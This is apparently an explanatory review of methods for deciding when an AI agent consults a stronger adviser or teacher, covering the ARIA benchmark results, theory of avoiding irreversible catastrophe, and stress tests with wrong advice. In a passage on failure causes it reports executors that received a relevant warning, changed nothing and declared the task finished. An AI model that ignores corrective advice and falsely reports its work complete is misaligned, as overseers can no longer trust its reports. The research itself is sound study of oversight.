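On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the executor alone solved 18% of 50 tasks for $11.48. The advisor model solved 62% when it did all the work itself, for $45.90. With ARIA the executor solved 48% for $22.09. Sowietzki and colleagues compare two ratios:

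- share of the gap recovered: (48 − 18) / (62 − 18) = 68%
- share of the extra cost: (22.09 − 11.48) / (45.90 − 11.48) = 31%

Giving a random 31% of the tasks to the strong model would have cost the same and solved only about 32%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, ARIA recovered 44% of the gap for 30% of the extra cost. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a telephone company, it recovered 81% for 15%.

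The table compares ARIA with other ways of timing the advice. Each entry gives an average over three runs and the cost of a whole run.

| Who works, and when it gets advice | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Strong model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |
| Cheap model, advice at the start only | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
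| Cheap model, advice at fixed points | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Cheap model, advice at every chance, up to four | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Cheap model, advice at random points | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Cheap model, advice when the coordinating model asks | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |

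Timing clearly mattered on the software tasks, where ARIA's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with random timing, with only slightly more advice (2.8 consultations per task against 2.5). Its 6.7-point lead over asking at fixed points is less certain. That lead is 10 extra successes in 150 attempts at the same 50 tasks, and with so few tasks, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA did no better than asking at fixed points or at every chance, though it was somewhat cheaper than both.

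Asking late also gave ARIA an advantage over asking at random times. On the software tasks, over half of its consultations came just before delivery, often when the latest output looked fine. The random choices during training allow a direct estimate of the value of this late advice. When the executor was about to deliver output without errors and hadn't yet had advice, consulting raised the chance of success by 54 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 85). Even 15 points is well above the 3 needed to justify consulting. Part of this gain may come from the extra round of revision that the system allows when the advisor finds a problem, rather than from the advice itself, since no baseline gave the executor another round without advice.

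Judging advice by the next step alone would have been misleading. When the executor was well into a software task, had just hit an error and had already received advice, consulting again made the next step 35 points less likely to run without errors. The estimated effect on final success was still positive, at 23 points, although the interval around that estimate just includes zero.

### What a solved task has to be worth

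Which system a designer should use depends on the value of a solved task, so ARIA's share of the gap per dollar isn't enough to choose by. Sowietzki and colleagues also tested the rule of asking at every chance with a limit of ten consultations instead of four. On the software tasks, it solved 54.7%, more than ARIA, for $27.81 and with nearly twice as many consultations. The next table gives the price of each step up from the cheapest option.

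| Step | Extra tasks solved, out of 50 | Extra cost | Cost per extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the cheap model alone to ARIA | 15 | $10.61 | $0.71 |
| From ARIA to asking at every chance, up to ten | 3.3 | $5.72 | $1.72 |
| From there to the strong model alone | 3.7 | $18.09 | $4.93 |

By these averages, ARIA is the best of the four options if a solved task is worth between $0.71 and $1.72. Above about $5, the strong model should do all the work, and paying a programmer to fix the same bug by hand would normally cost much more than that. The case for a paid adviser is better where there are very many tasks, each worth little, or where the strong model is in short supply. More advice can also lower the success rate, as it did on τ²-bench when the limit was raised to ten.

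A consultation also adds to the cost through the work it causes. On the software tasks, ARIA made about 139 consultations per run at $0.049 each, or $6.81 in total. The remaining $3.80 of its extra cost presumably came mostly from further work by the executor, which the penalty in ARIA's training doesn't cover.

### Advice that goes unused

If the agent acts on advice with probability u, the expected gain from asking is multiplied by u, but what the agent loses by asking stays the same. With u at 0.6, asking about the rattle is worth 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.13 repairs instead of 0.25.

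This happened often on the software tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts by their main cause. When the executor worked alone, 86% of its failures came mainly from not checking its work properly. With ARIA that share fell to 34%, but 58% of failures came mainly from the executor ignoring what it was told. In a sample that people checked by hand, the executor had received the relevant warning, changed nothing and declared the task finished. The sorting is approximate, and it was done by the same strong model that gave the advice. People agreed with the model's main label in 35 of 40 sampled cases overall, but in only 7 of 10 for ARIA.

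ARIA learns from final results, so its averages already account for ignored advice. It kept asking before delivery on the software tasks even though the executor ignored 36–40% of the advice given then. But a controller that only decides when to ask can't make the executor use the advice. On τ²-bench, where the executor ignored less than 7%, advice closed more of the gap.

Torrey and Taylor encountered a simpler version of the problem. Students that started with high estimates for untried actions kept trying those actions instead of repeating the ones the teacher had advised, so Torrey and Taylor used students with low starting estimates in their experiments.

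### Letting the working model decide

The opposite design lets the model doing the work decide when to ask for help. Sowietzki and colleagues describe two examples from 2026. In Anthropic's advisor strategy, a cheaper model can call a stronger one as a tool whenever it chooses. Anthropic recommends asking before settling on an approach, before declaring the work finished, and when progress stalls or the approach changes. SWE-Protégé, by Kon and colleagues, trains a small software-engineering model to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the answer.

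This design has advantages. The working model has access to the details of the task, whereas ARIA's controller receives one of 24 states and can't distinguish a misread specification from a typing error. The working model can also ask a specific question, and it can ask at any moment instead of waiting for a decision point. An untrained version needs no practice runs. Training like SWE-Protégé's also addresses ignored advice, which ARIA does not.

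The risk, as in the rattle example, is that a model that doesn't notice its mistake has no reason to ask for advice. In the baseline where the coordinating model decided when to consult the advisor, it did so only 0.4 to 0.6 times per task, mostly in the last third of the work. On the software tasks, 83% of its failures were still failures to check the work. Ignoring advice was not the main cause of any failure, but the model had received little advice.

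This baseline is weak evidence against the opposing design. The coordinating model was not trained to decide when to ask, and Anthropic's recommendations appeared only as the fixed-point rule, which did much better on the software tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues did not test SWE-Protégé. They also cite 2024 studies which found that language models are poor at locating their own errors and judging their confidence, but newer models may be better at both. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the model ask at any point and requiring a consultation before delivery.

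### When the price or the models change

Updating a table like ARIA's takes no new training runs if only the price changes, because the stored runs still show which consultations led to success. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the averages from the stored runs with a penalty 3.5 times as high. Consultations on the software tasks fell from 2.8 to 2.0 per task, the cost from $22.09 to $18.78 and the success rate from 48% to 34%. The higher penalty therefore saved $3.31 but left seven fewer tasks solved. The recalculated averages are less reliable for choices that the original rule seldom made, because the stored runs contain few examples of them.

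A new executor or advisor changes the gain from advice as well as its price, so the old runs may no longer apply. Even with the same models, the tables from ARIA's three training runs on each benchmark differed for many states. The runs used only 20 to 52 different training tasks, and for the software and command-line tests the researchers excluded tasks that neither model could solve. Moving to another kind of work would also require new training, since most of the useful advice came just before delivery on the software tasks but in the middle of the conversation on τ²-bench.

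A frozen table can't detect such changes. If a better executor no longer needs a check before delivery, the controller will keep running the check and have no evidence of what would have happened without it. Skipping the check at random in a small share of tasks would provide that evidence, just as occasional probes reveal whether a dropped teacher has recovered.

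## Acting where a mistake cannot be undone

An agent can find out whether it still needs a check by occasionally skipping it, but only if it survives the test. Suppose a pump has two unmarked valves, one that relieves the pressure and one that bursts the casing. Opening one will show the agent which is which, but half the time it will destroy the pump.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the same problem with two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action A. If it ever takes action B, it enters a trap, where it can never earn anything again. In the second, A and B are swapped. Whatever rule the agent follows, it has at least an even chance of starting with the wrong action in one of the two environments, so its expected loss there is at least about half of all the reward available, however long the run.

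Ordinary regret theory avoids this problem by assumption. Most bandit proofs limit the reward in each round to between 0 and 1, so a single trial can't add more than 1 to the regret. Proofs for longer tasks usually assume that the agent starts afresh after each attempt, or that it can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out a less obvious way to avoid the problem, which is to compare the agent with the benchmark only in the states that the agent reaches. An agent in a trap then accumulates no further regret, because no action would do better there. Under assumptions like these, the agent can try everything. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

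### Small risks compound

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%.

A low average risk isn't enough either. Suppose the average risk per step over T steps is 1/√T, which falls at the same rate as the average regret of a good bandit rule. Over 100 steps the average risk is 10%, and the agent has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving. Over 10,000 steps the average risk is 1%, but the chance of surviving is practically zero.

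Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore change the objective. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the teacher (their word is mentor), who shows the action it would take. The payoff m(t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

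m(1) × m(2) × … × m(T),

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Its regret is the teacher's product minus its own. If the teacher would survive with probability 99% and the agent survives with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03.

The agent's total regret, not just its average per step, must approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The number of questions it asks its teacher must also grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent learns only from the teacher's answers and never sees the payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

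### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet both requirements in general. Suppose each situation is a dial reading between 0 and 1, and there are two possible repairs. They divide the dial into equal sections. In each section, one repair is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing which repair is safe in one section does not help predict which is safe in the next.

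Suppose there are 100 sections and the wrong repair has an average risk of 0.25%. An agent that has asked the teacher about half of the sections has to guess in the others, and will be wrong in about half of those. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.2%, while the teacher would certainly survive.

Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the sections can also be narrower. Each wrong guess is less dangerous in a narrower section, since the risk has less room to build up between boundaries. But if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the number of sections can grow at a rate between the two. The agent then leaves most sections unexplored, and the total risk keeps rising. In the worst case, the agent's regret approaches 1.

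### Acting alone only in familiar situations

The agent can succeed if two assumptions hold. The first, local generalization, is that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. If the teacher cleaned the filter in a situation at distance d from the present one, cleaning it now adds a risk of at most L × d, where L is a constant.

The sections on the dial satisfy this assumption, so a second one has to exclude them. The teacher's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. "Clean the filter below some reading and replace the valve above it" describes such a class. A class that allows a separate choice in each of any number of sections doesn't qualify. (For the first class, the proof also needs the situations to be somewhat spread out, so that an opponent can't pick each reading exactly.)

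One of the algorithm's two parts is a version of Hedge, an exponential-weight rule like EXP4. It lowers the weight of candidate policies that disagree with the teacher's answers. At each step it draws one policy and proposes that policy's action. The agent asks the teacher at random steps so that this part has answers to learn from.

The other part is a check for familiarity. The agent looks for an earlier situation, within a set distance of the current one, in which the teacher took the proposed action. It acts alone if it finds one and asks the teacher otherwise.

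Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The total extra risk is at most

L × distance threshold × number of mistakes.

With L = 1, a threshold of 0.001 and 30 mistakes, that is 3 percentage points. A designer who expects a longer run sets a smaller threshold from the start, so the total risk can fall as the planned run gets longer.

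Suppose situations are points between 0 and 1, and the check makes the agent ask whenever no earlier question lies within 0.05. Any two questions are then more than 0.05 apart, so there can be at most 20. The real algorithm can ask more often because it compares a situation only with earlier ones where the teacher took the proposed action. With two actions, the check produces at most 40 questions, plus one for each time the learner proposes the wrong action.

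The number grows quickly with more features. If two situations count as close when they differ by at most 0.05 in every feature, the limit rises from 20 for one feature to 20 × 20 = 400 for two. The last two columns of the table use the growth rates that Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Most questions in the simplified case | Questions in a million steps | Increase in run length that halves the limit on extra risk |
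|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 400 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 3 | 8,000 | 178,000 | 256 times |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 534,000 | 4 million times |

With ten features, the agent may need its teacher in more than half of the first million steps. The 2025 paper describes such growth in the need for a teacher as "only barely sublinear" and suggests starting the agent with recorded examples, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

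### From survival to reward

An agent that never touches the pump is safe but does nothing useful. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many possible states. The agent and teacher start from the same state and then follow separate trajectories, and regret is the teacher's total reward minus the agent's. If the agent falls into a trap at the first step, its regret therefore includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

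The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first, which is standard, adapts a learner that sees the right answer at every step so that it can learn from answers shown only at random steps. If it sees one answer in ten, the limit on its mistakes is ten times the original learner's limit for a run a tenth as long.

The second reduction adds the familiarity check to any such learner, turning a limit on its mistakes into a limit on its catastrophic risk. The earlier paper proved this only for its own version of Hedge.

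The third shows that an algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as its teacher. If its extra risk is at most R, it loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward over T steps. With R at 0.03, that is about 0.03 per step. This holds because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour must be safe for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that measure how likely the agent's actions are to lead it away from the states the teacher would have reached. It then adds the reward lost by being in worse states to the reward lost by acting worse in them.

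The agent tries to act as its teacher would. It doesn't use rewards even when they are available, and nothing in the method leads it to look for a better way to act.

### Agents that can improve on a safe teacher

Kosoy's agent can do better than its teacher (here called an advisor). It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the teacher behaves. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the teacher never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates the step to the teacher.

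The teacher must also have some minimum chance of taking the best action in each state. The technician in the earlier example cleans the filter nine times in ten and otherwise replaces the valve, which fixes 71% of faults. Both repairs are safe, so the agent can eventually learn to replace the valve every time and fix 80%.

For a planning horizon of 10,000 steps, the theorem's growth rates give a total loss of about 1,000 and about 10 delegations, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are large because both bounds grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, so in a long enough run the agent could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent will probably never see the exact same state twice.

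*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes far weaker assumptions about the environment. Its agent considers a countable set of world-models, which can include every model that a computer could simulate. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to defer to the teacher, it samples one model of the world and one of the teacher from its beliefs. It defers if the teacher's expected reward under those two models exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin. It also defers if all its own plans have a worst-case value of zero.

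This pessimism discourages the agent from doing anything for the first time. Suppose nobody has ever run the pump with its relief valve shut. A model in which doing so ends all reward fits the record exactly as well as the true one. While that model stays in the set, any plan to shut the valve has a worst-case value of zero. If w is the initial probability of the true model, and the disaster model is c times as probable, the chance that the agent ever causes the event before the teacher does is at most

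(1 − β) / (c × w).

If c and w are both 0.01, β must be 0.999999 to bring this limit down to 1%. With β at 0.95, the formula gives 500, which guarantees nothing. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or know that it is dangerous, as long as a program can recognise it within set limits of time and memory.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its teacher, while its chance of deferring falls to zero. The proof gives no estimate of how long this takes, and the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

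In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent's routine earns 0.9 per step. An untried plan can improve on this by at most 0.1, so the agent rejects any such plan that it thinks has more than about a 0.01% chance of leaving it stuck at −1,000. When even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a teacher acts instead.

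The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen teacher for a stretch of steps from time to time, which is its only deliberate exploration. The chance of starting such a stretch falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a known rate of learning, since it matches or beats its best teacher, to within any fixed margin, in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. No computer could run this idealised agent exactly, however.

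An agent with several teachers avoids only the actions that all of them would avoid. Adding a skilled but reckless teacher can therefore increase the agent's reward while making it less safe.

### Handing over when danger rises

Practical versions of the familiarity check are older than these proofs. García and Fernández (2012) describe one in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent stores situations that a safe but mediocre controller has handled, along with the actions it took. When a new situation is close to a stored one, the agent repeats the stored action with a little random variation. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over. They applied this to car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and running a simulated business. With more variation, the agent finds improvements sooner but also causes more damage.

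In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the teacher take over in response to measured danger rather than unfamiliarity. Their student learns to change lanes on a simulated motorway. Its safety cost rises as the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds, reaching 0.5 at 0.6 seconds. Once the cost passes a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode.

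After each round of training, the threshold changes by 0.5 × (target rate − recent rate of intervention). With a target of 5%, a recent rate of 3% raises the threshold by 0.01, and a rate of 15% lowers it by 0.05. A safer student therefore gets more freedom. But the threshold keeps rising, up to a maximum, as long as the teacher intervenes in less than 5% of steps, so the rule never sets a fixed standard of safety.

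| Driver, in medium traffic | Average reward | Episodes with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 16.3 | 75% | 20.3 |
| Teacher | 30.4 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Trained student | 47.3 | 1% | 21.8 |

The teacher was safe but slow because it had trained on a simpler road without the rewards of the new task. The trained student crashed in 6% of episodes when a fixed intervention setting replaced the adaptive threshold.

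These results show fewer crashes during learning, but they don't show that a first crash can be avoided. Every crash reset the simulation, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that their analysis guarantees safety. At a 1% crash rate, a car has only a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash. The trained student crashed in 9% of episodes when the surrounding vehicles followed recorded movements from a real American highway. The trigger responds only after the cost has risen, so it can't help with a danger that gives no warning, such as the wrong valve on the pump.

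### When the teacher is unsafe, absent or getting worse

All the theoretical guarantees depend on the teacher. If the teacher has a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step, an agent that performs exactly as well has zero regret but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent when no nearly safe teacher exists.

Methods that reason about the teacher can also be misled by the teacher's own mistakes. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe because the teacher might take it, so if the teacher has a fatal habit, the agent treats that as safe too. Cohen and Hutter's scheme protects only against events that have never happened. If the teacher once does something whose damage shows up much later, the scheme no longer stops the agent from doing it again.

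A teacher doesn't have to recognise every danger, however. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor who watches and intervenes may overlook a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the supervisor would never carry out. This is a reason to have the teacher choose the action in unfamiliar situations instead of only vetoing the agent's choices.

A teacher that gets worse is harder to deal with. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's policy is fixed, and their agent keeps old answers permanently. Answers given before the teacher declined remain useful in familiar situations. But the agent asks new questions mostly in unfamiliar situations, where it has nothing to compare the answers with. Tests that detect a declining teacher from a run of bad results don't help if the first bad result is fatal. A designer could instead have the agent repeat some old questions whose safe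 answers are well established, and stop it from acting alone or on new advice if the answers change for no good reason.

Sometimes there is no teacher to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give the agent the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with distance from a familiar situation where acting is known to help. An agent that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep regret low in every case, because one trial could lose more than the whole run could earn, while never acting could mean missing a reward of 1 at every step.

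Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation and where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. Its average regret approaches zero if situations keep coming from one fixed distribution. The method depends on having a safe way to do nothing, such as a robot lawnmower switching itself off. A car in the fast lane can't simply stop.

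### Mistaking the new for the familiar

The familiarity check also assumes that the agent measures similarity correctly. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. The agent needs to know how far each new X-ray is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know how to describe an X-ray in full. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

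A detector that rarely fails can still undo the guarantee. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, mistakes 1% of them for familiar ones and acts alone in those. If each of these ten actions has a 10% chance of ending the run, the agent has a 35% chance of surviving them all. The limit on the harm from a mistake no longer applies, because the agent relied on an earlier answer from a situation that wasn't similar. A stricter threshold makes the agent ask for help more often, but it won't catch a dangerous situation that the detector rates as almost identical to a safe one.

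## Testing an arbitration rule

An arbitration rule is safest to test in a simulation or on recorded tasks, where mistakes do no lasting harm. Suppose an agent working with a technician fixes 75% of faults. The rule may be good at choosing when to rely on the agent and when on the technician. But the technician may be so good that any rule would work, or the agent might have learned just as much alone. The following six comparisons, made in order, help distinguish such explanations.

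| Comparison | What it rules out if the rule does better |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent alone | The agent didn't need a teacher |
| 2. The teacher alone | The teacher didn't need the agent |
| 3. Constant advice | Having advice is enough, and the rule adds nothing |
| 4. The same amount of advice at random moments | The rule gets only the amount right, not the timing |
| 5. Other uses of the same total budget, including the teacher's cost | The gain comes from spending more |
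| 6. The agent after the teacher leaves, against one that never had a teacher | The pair does well, but the agent has learned nothing lasting |

All the runs should use the same tasks and the same starting agent, with several random seeds.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan made several of these comparisons in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026). Their agent learns to walk to a named object in a simulated grid world and can ask a small language model for its next move. A controller asks only when a cautious estimate of the answer's value exceeds the penalty for asking. The table gives averages over 20 seeds, with calls to the model totalled over 60 episodes.

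| Rule | Reward per episode | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| Controller | 0.122 | 75 |

Constant advice did worse than none because the language model's poor moves overrode a policy that was improving. The controller did better than both, but the fourth comparison changes the interpretation. With about 87 calls each, the controller earned 0.116, random timing 0.097 and a schedule that used its calls early 0.106. Only the lead over random timing was statistically reliable, and it disappeared with a larger adviser. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking rarely, and a designer could get much of it from the early schedule. (ARIA, by contrast, clearly beat random timing on software tasks in the tests by Sowietzki and colleagues.)

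Randomly timed advice can be too weak a baseline. In a simple maze in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, students given 5,000 pieces of advice at random times did no better than students given none, while every other schedule helped. Useful extra controls are an early advice schedule and a task where the agent needs no help. On one such task, the controller of Shihab and colleagues still made about 90 calls.

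For the fifth comparison, the number of calls is a poor measure of resource use. *Learning to Ask* (2026) counts tokens instead, weighting each output token as six input tokens. A call with 2,000 input and 100 output tokens counts as 2,600 units, while one with the same input and 3,000 output tokens counts as 20,000. The total should include the tokens the agent uses to decide whether to ask, since the language-model populations described earlier showed no clear benefit from peers at equal token use. If the advice uses as many resources as 400 practice attempts, the agent without a teacher should get 400 more attempts.

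The last comparison can reverse a conclusion. In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model writes strategies and hints into a student's training prompts and revises them as the student learns. Tested on household tasks without hints, these students succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than students trained on reward alone, while students trained with a fixed set of written skills succeeded 8.1 points less often. *SafeExplorer* (2026) likewise tests simulated robots with their recovery helper switched off. On one robot, its method did better than the alternatives without the helper, but worse than it did with the helper, so the robot still partly depended on help.

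When Shihab and colleagues extended training to 500 episodes, the controller's lead over never asking shrank to 0.016 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Changing the teacher on purpose

A rule can pass all six comparisons with a steady teacher and still fail when the teacher changes. A basic stress test gives the agent normal advice, then reversed advice, then normal advice again. If there are two possible repairs and a technician recommends the right one 80% of the time, the reversed advice is wrong 80% of the time. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can learn to do the opposite of what it's told and lose little, so the tester should also try replacing the advice with random recommendations, which carry no information.

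*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tests a program that sends each prompt to one of three language models, in three phases of 608 prompts each. In the second phase, one model's quality score fell from about 0.92 to 0.75 while its price stayed the same, and its share of the prompts fell from 71% to 50%. After its quality returned, the average reward recovered to 97.5% of its original level, but the model's share rose only to 54%. Measuring reward alone would not have shown that the program still sent this model far fewer prompts than before. In further tests, a longer third phase brought reward closer to its original level, so ending a test too soon can make a slow recovery look like no recovery.

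The agent also needs enough of its advice budget left to respond. Shihab and colleagues moved the goal partway through one test, but the agent had nearly used up its calls by then, so the test couldn't distinguish between the rules.

Next, the tester can make the teacher wrong in only one kind of situation, for example by reversing the technician's advice for temperature alarms but not for pressure alarms. The agent should then rely less on the technician for temperature alarms only. If it also relies less on the technician for pressure alarms, the rule is causing it to discard good advice.

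In the last stress test, the teacher is confidently wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a plausible but wrong suggestion, written by a program that knows the right answer, to ordinary tasks that remain solvable. The researchers tested five models on six benchmarks, and scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations. On command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their ordinary scores, which were almost equal.

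An agent that ignored all advice would pass this test, so the test also needs correct advice in the same wording. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models with both wrong and correct advice. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published method for resisting wrong peers helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers, but it also made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections when the peers were right. The test should also vary the wording, because wrong peers who expressed great certainty changed 18.6% of correct answers, while a plain statement changed 22.8%.

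### What to record

Reliance is easiest to measure as the share of disagreements in which the agent follows the teacher, because when the two agree, the agent's action doesn't show whose judgement it used. After each change in the teacher, the tester should record how much reward the agent loses and how many rounds pass before reliance falls or recovers.

In the invented example below, the technician succeeds on 90% of faults for 300 rounds, on 30% for the next 300 and on 90% for the last 300. Working alone, the agent succeeds on 60% throughout. Each rule starts with the technician, switches completely to the agent after a delay and later switches back. The best sequence of choices would give 720 successes.

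| Invented numbers | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over 900 rounds | 75% | 75% |
| Rounds until reliance falls | 100 | 20 |
| Successes lost after the technician gets worse | 30 | 6 |
| Rounds until reliance recovers | 50 | 130 |
| Successes lost after the technician recovers | 15 | 39 |

Rule B is the better choice if bad advice can damage the pump. But if the technician's bad spells lasted only 20 rounds and the delays stayed the same, Rule A would never stop following the technician and would lose 6 successes per spell. Rule B would stop just as the technician recovered and would lose 45.

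An agent can act on bad advice less often and still earn less reward. Shihab and colleagues added a check that lets the agent reject an answer after receiving it, although asking still reduces its reward. With the check, the agent acted on about 47% of corrupted answers instead of all of them, but it also rejected about a third of the good ones. When half the answers were corrupted, the agent earned slightly more reward without the check.

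### The students that preferred low-reward teachers

A December 2025 study by Mesto and Cruz, *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, reports that students choosing among several teachers overwhelmingly preferred the one with the lowest reward for success. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the details of the test, in which the student learns to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid, with a reward of 10 for arriving and −0.1 for each step.

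In one experiment, the goal cycled through five positions, moving every 10 episodes. Each of five teachers had trained on one position, and the program always selected the matching teacher. Mesto and Cruz varied the teachers' availability and accuracy from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2 and ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times.

| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
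| No teacher | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Both 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Both 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Both 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

(The two figures in the last row can't describe the same episodes. If 15% of attempts fail and success earns at most 10, the average reward can't exceed 8.5.)

Mesto and Cruz conclude that availability and accuracy must both reach about 0.6. The accuracy threshold probably owes a lot to two features of the design: the student obeys all the advice it receives, and wrong advice is always the action that the teacher rates worst. Suppose the best move brings the student one square closer to the goal and the worst takes it one square further away. With constant advice of accuracy a, the student's average progress per step is

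a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

At an accuracy of 0.6, the student takes about 90 steps to get from corner to corner, a distance of 18 squares. At 0.4, it moves away from the goal on average. If wrong advice were a random move, as likely to help as to hurt, a student with 0.4 accuracy would advance 0.4 squares per step and cover the same distance in about 45 steps.

Real advisers may fall below both thresholds. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) based some of its simulated advisers on people in an earlier trial, whose feedback was available 26.86% of the time and accurate 48.47% of the time. However, those people graded actions instead of naming the next one, so the thresholds may not apply to them.

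The preference for a low-reward teacher comes from a separate experiment in which the goal never moved. Five teachers had trained for the same goal with different rewards, and the student always chose the teacher with the highest total reward so far. It chose the "conservative" teacher, trained with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.05 per step, 93.16% of the time, and the teacher trained with 100 for the goal only 1.49% of the time.

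Mesto and Cruz suggest that teachers with small step penalties build up better totals during early failures, so the student keeps choosing them. But another teacher had a smaller penalty (−0.01) and a larger goal reward (10) than the conservative teacher. It would lose less on each step of a failed attempt, and its total on an 18-step route would be about 9.8, against about 4 for the conservative teacher. So the explanation can't account for the result by itself. The teachers also trained from different starting squares and with different amounts of exploration, either of which might have affected the choice.

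The teachers in this experiment also score the same task on different scales, so a reward of 100 from one doesn't represent 20 times as much achievement as a reward of 5 from another. The study doesn't report how often students succeeded with each teacher or how they did after the teachers left. The experiment is weak evidence that learning agents generally prefer cautious teachers, but it shows that summed rewards are a poor way to compare teachers who score success differently.

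### One answer or all future answers

The student on the grid could change which teacher it chose next, but it couldn't reject individual pieces of advice. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) separates these decisions. A system can change how much it relies on one contribution from a language model, or use accumulated evidence to change how much it relies on the model's future contributions.

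If the technician recommends cleaning a filter that the agent can see is new, the agent should reject that recommendation. But if the technician's previous 200 recommendations were good, one mistake gives the agent little reason to stop asking. An answer from a poor source may also be safe to use if it passes a reliable check. A test should therefore record separately whether the agent used each answer and how its reliance on the source changed afterwards.

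Samani and Atkeson list six things a system can adjust:

- whether the model or another source supplies the contribution;
- how much weight the contribution gets;
- when to ask for a new one;
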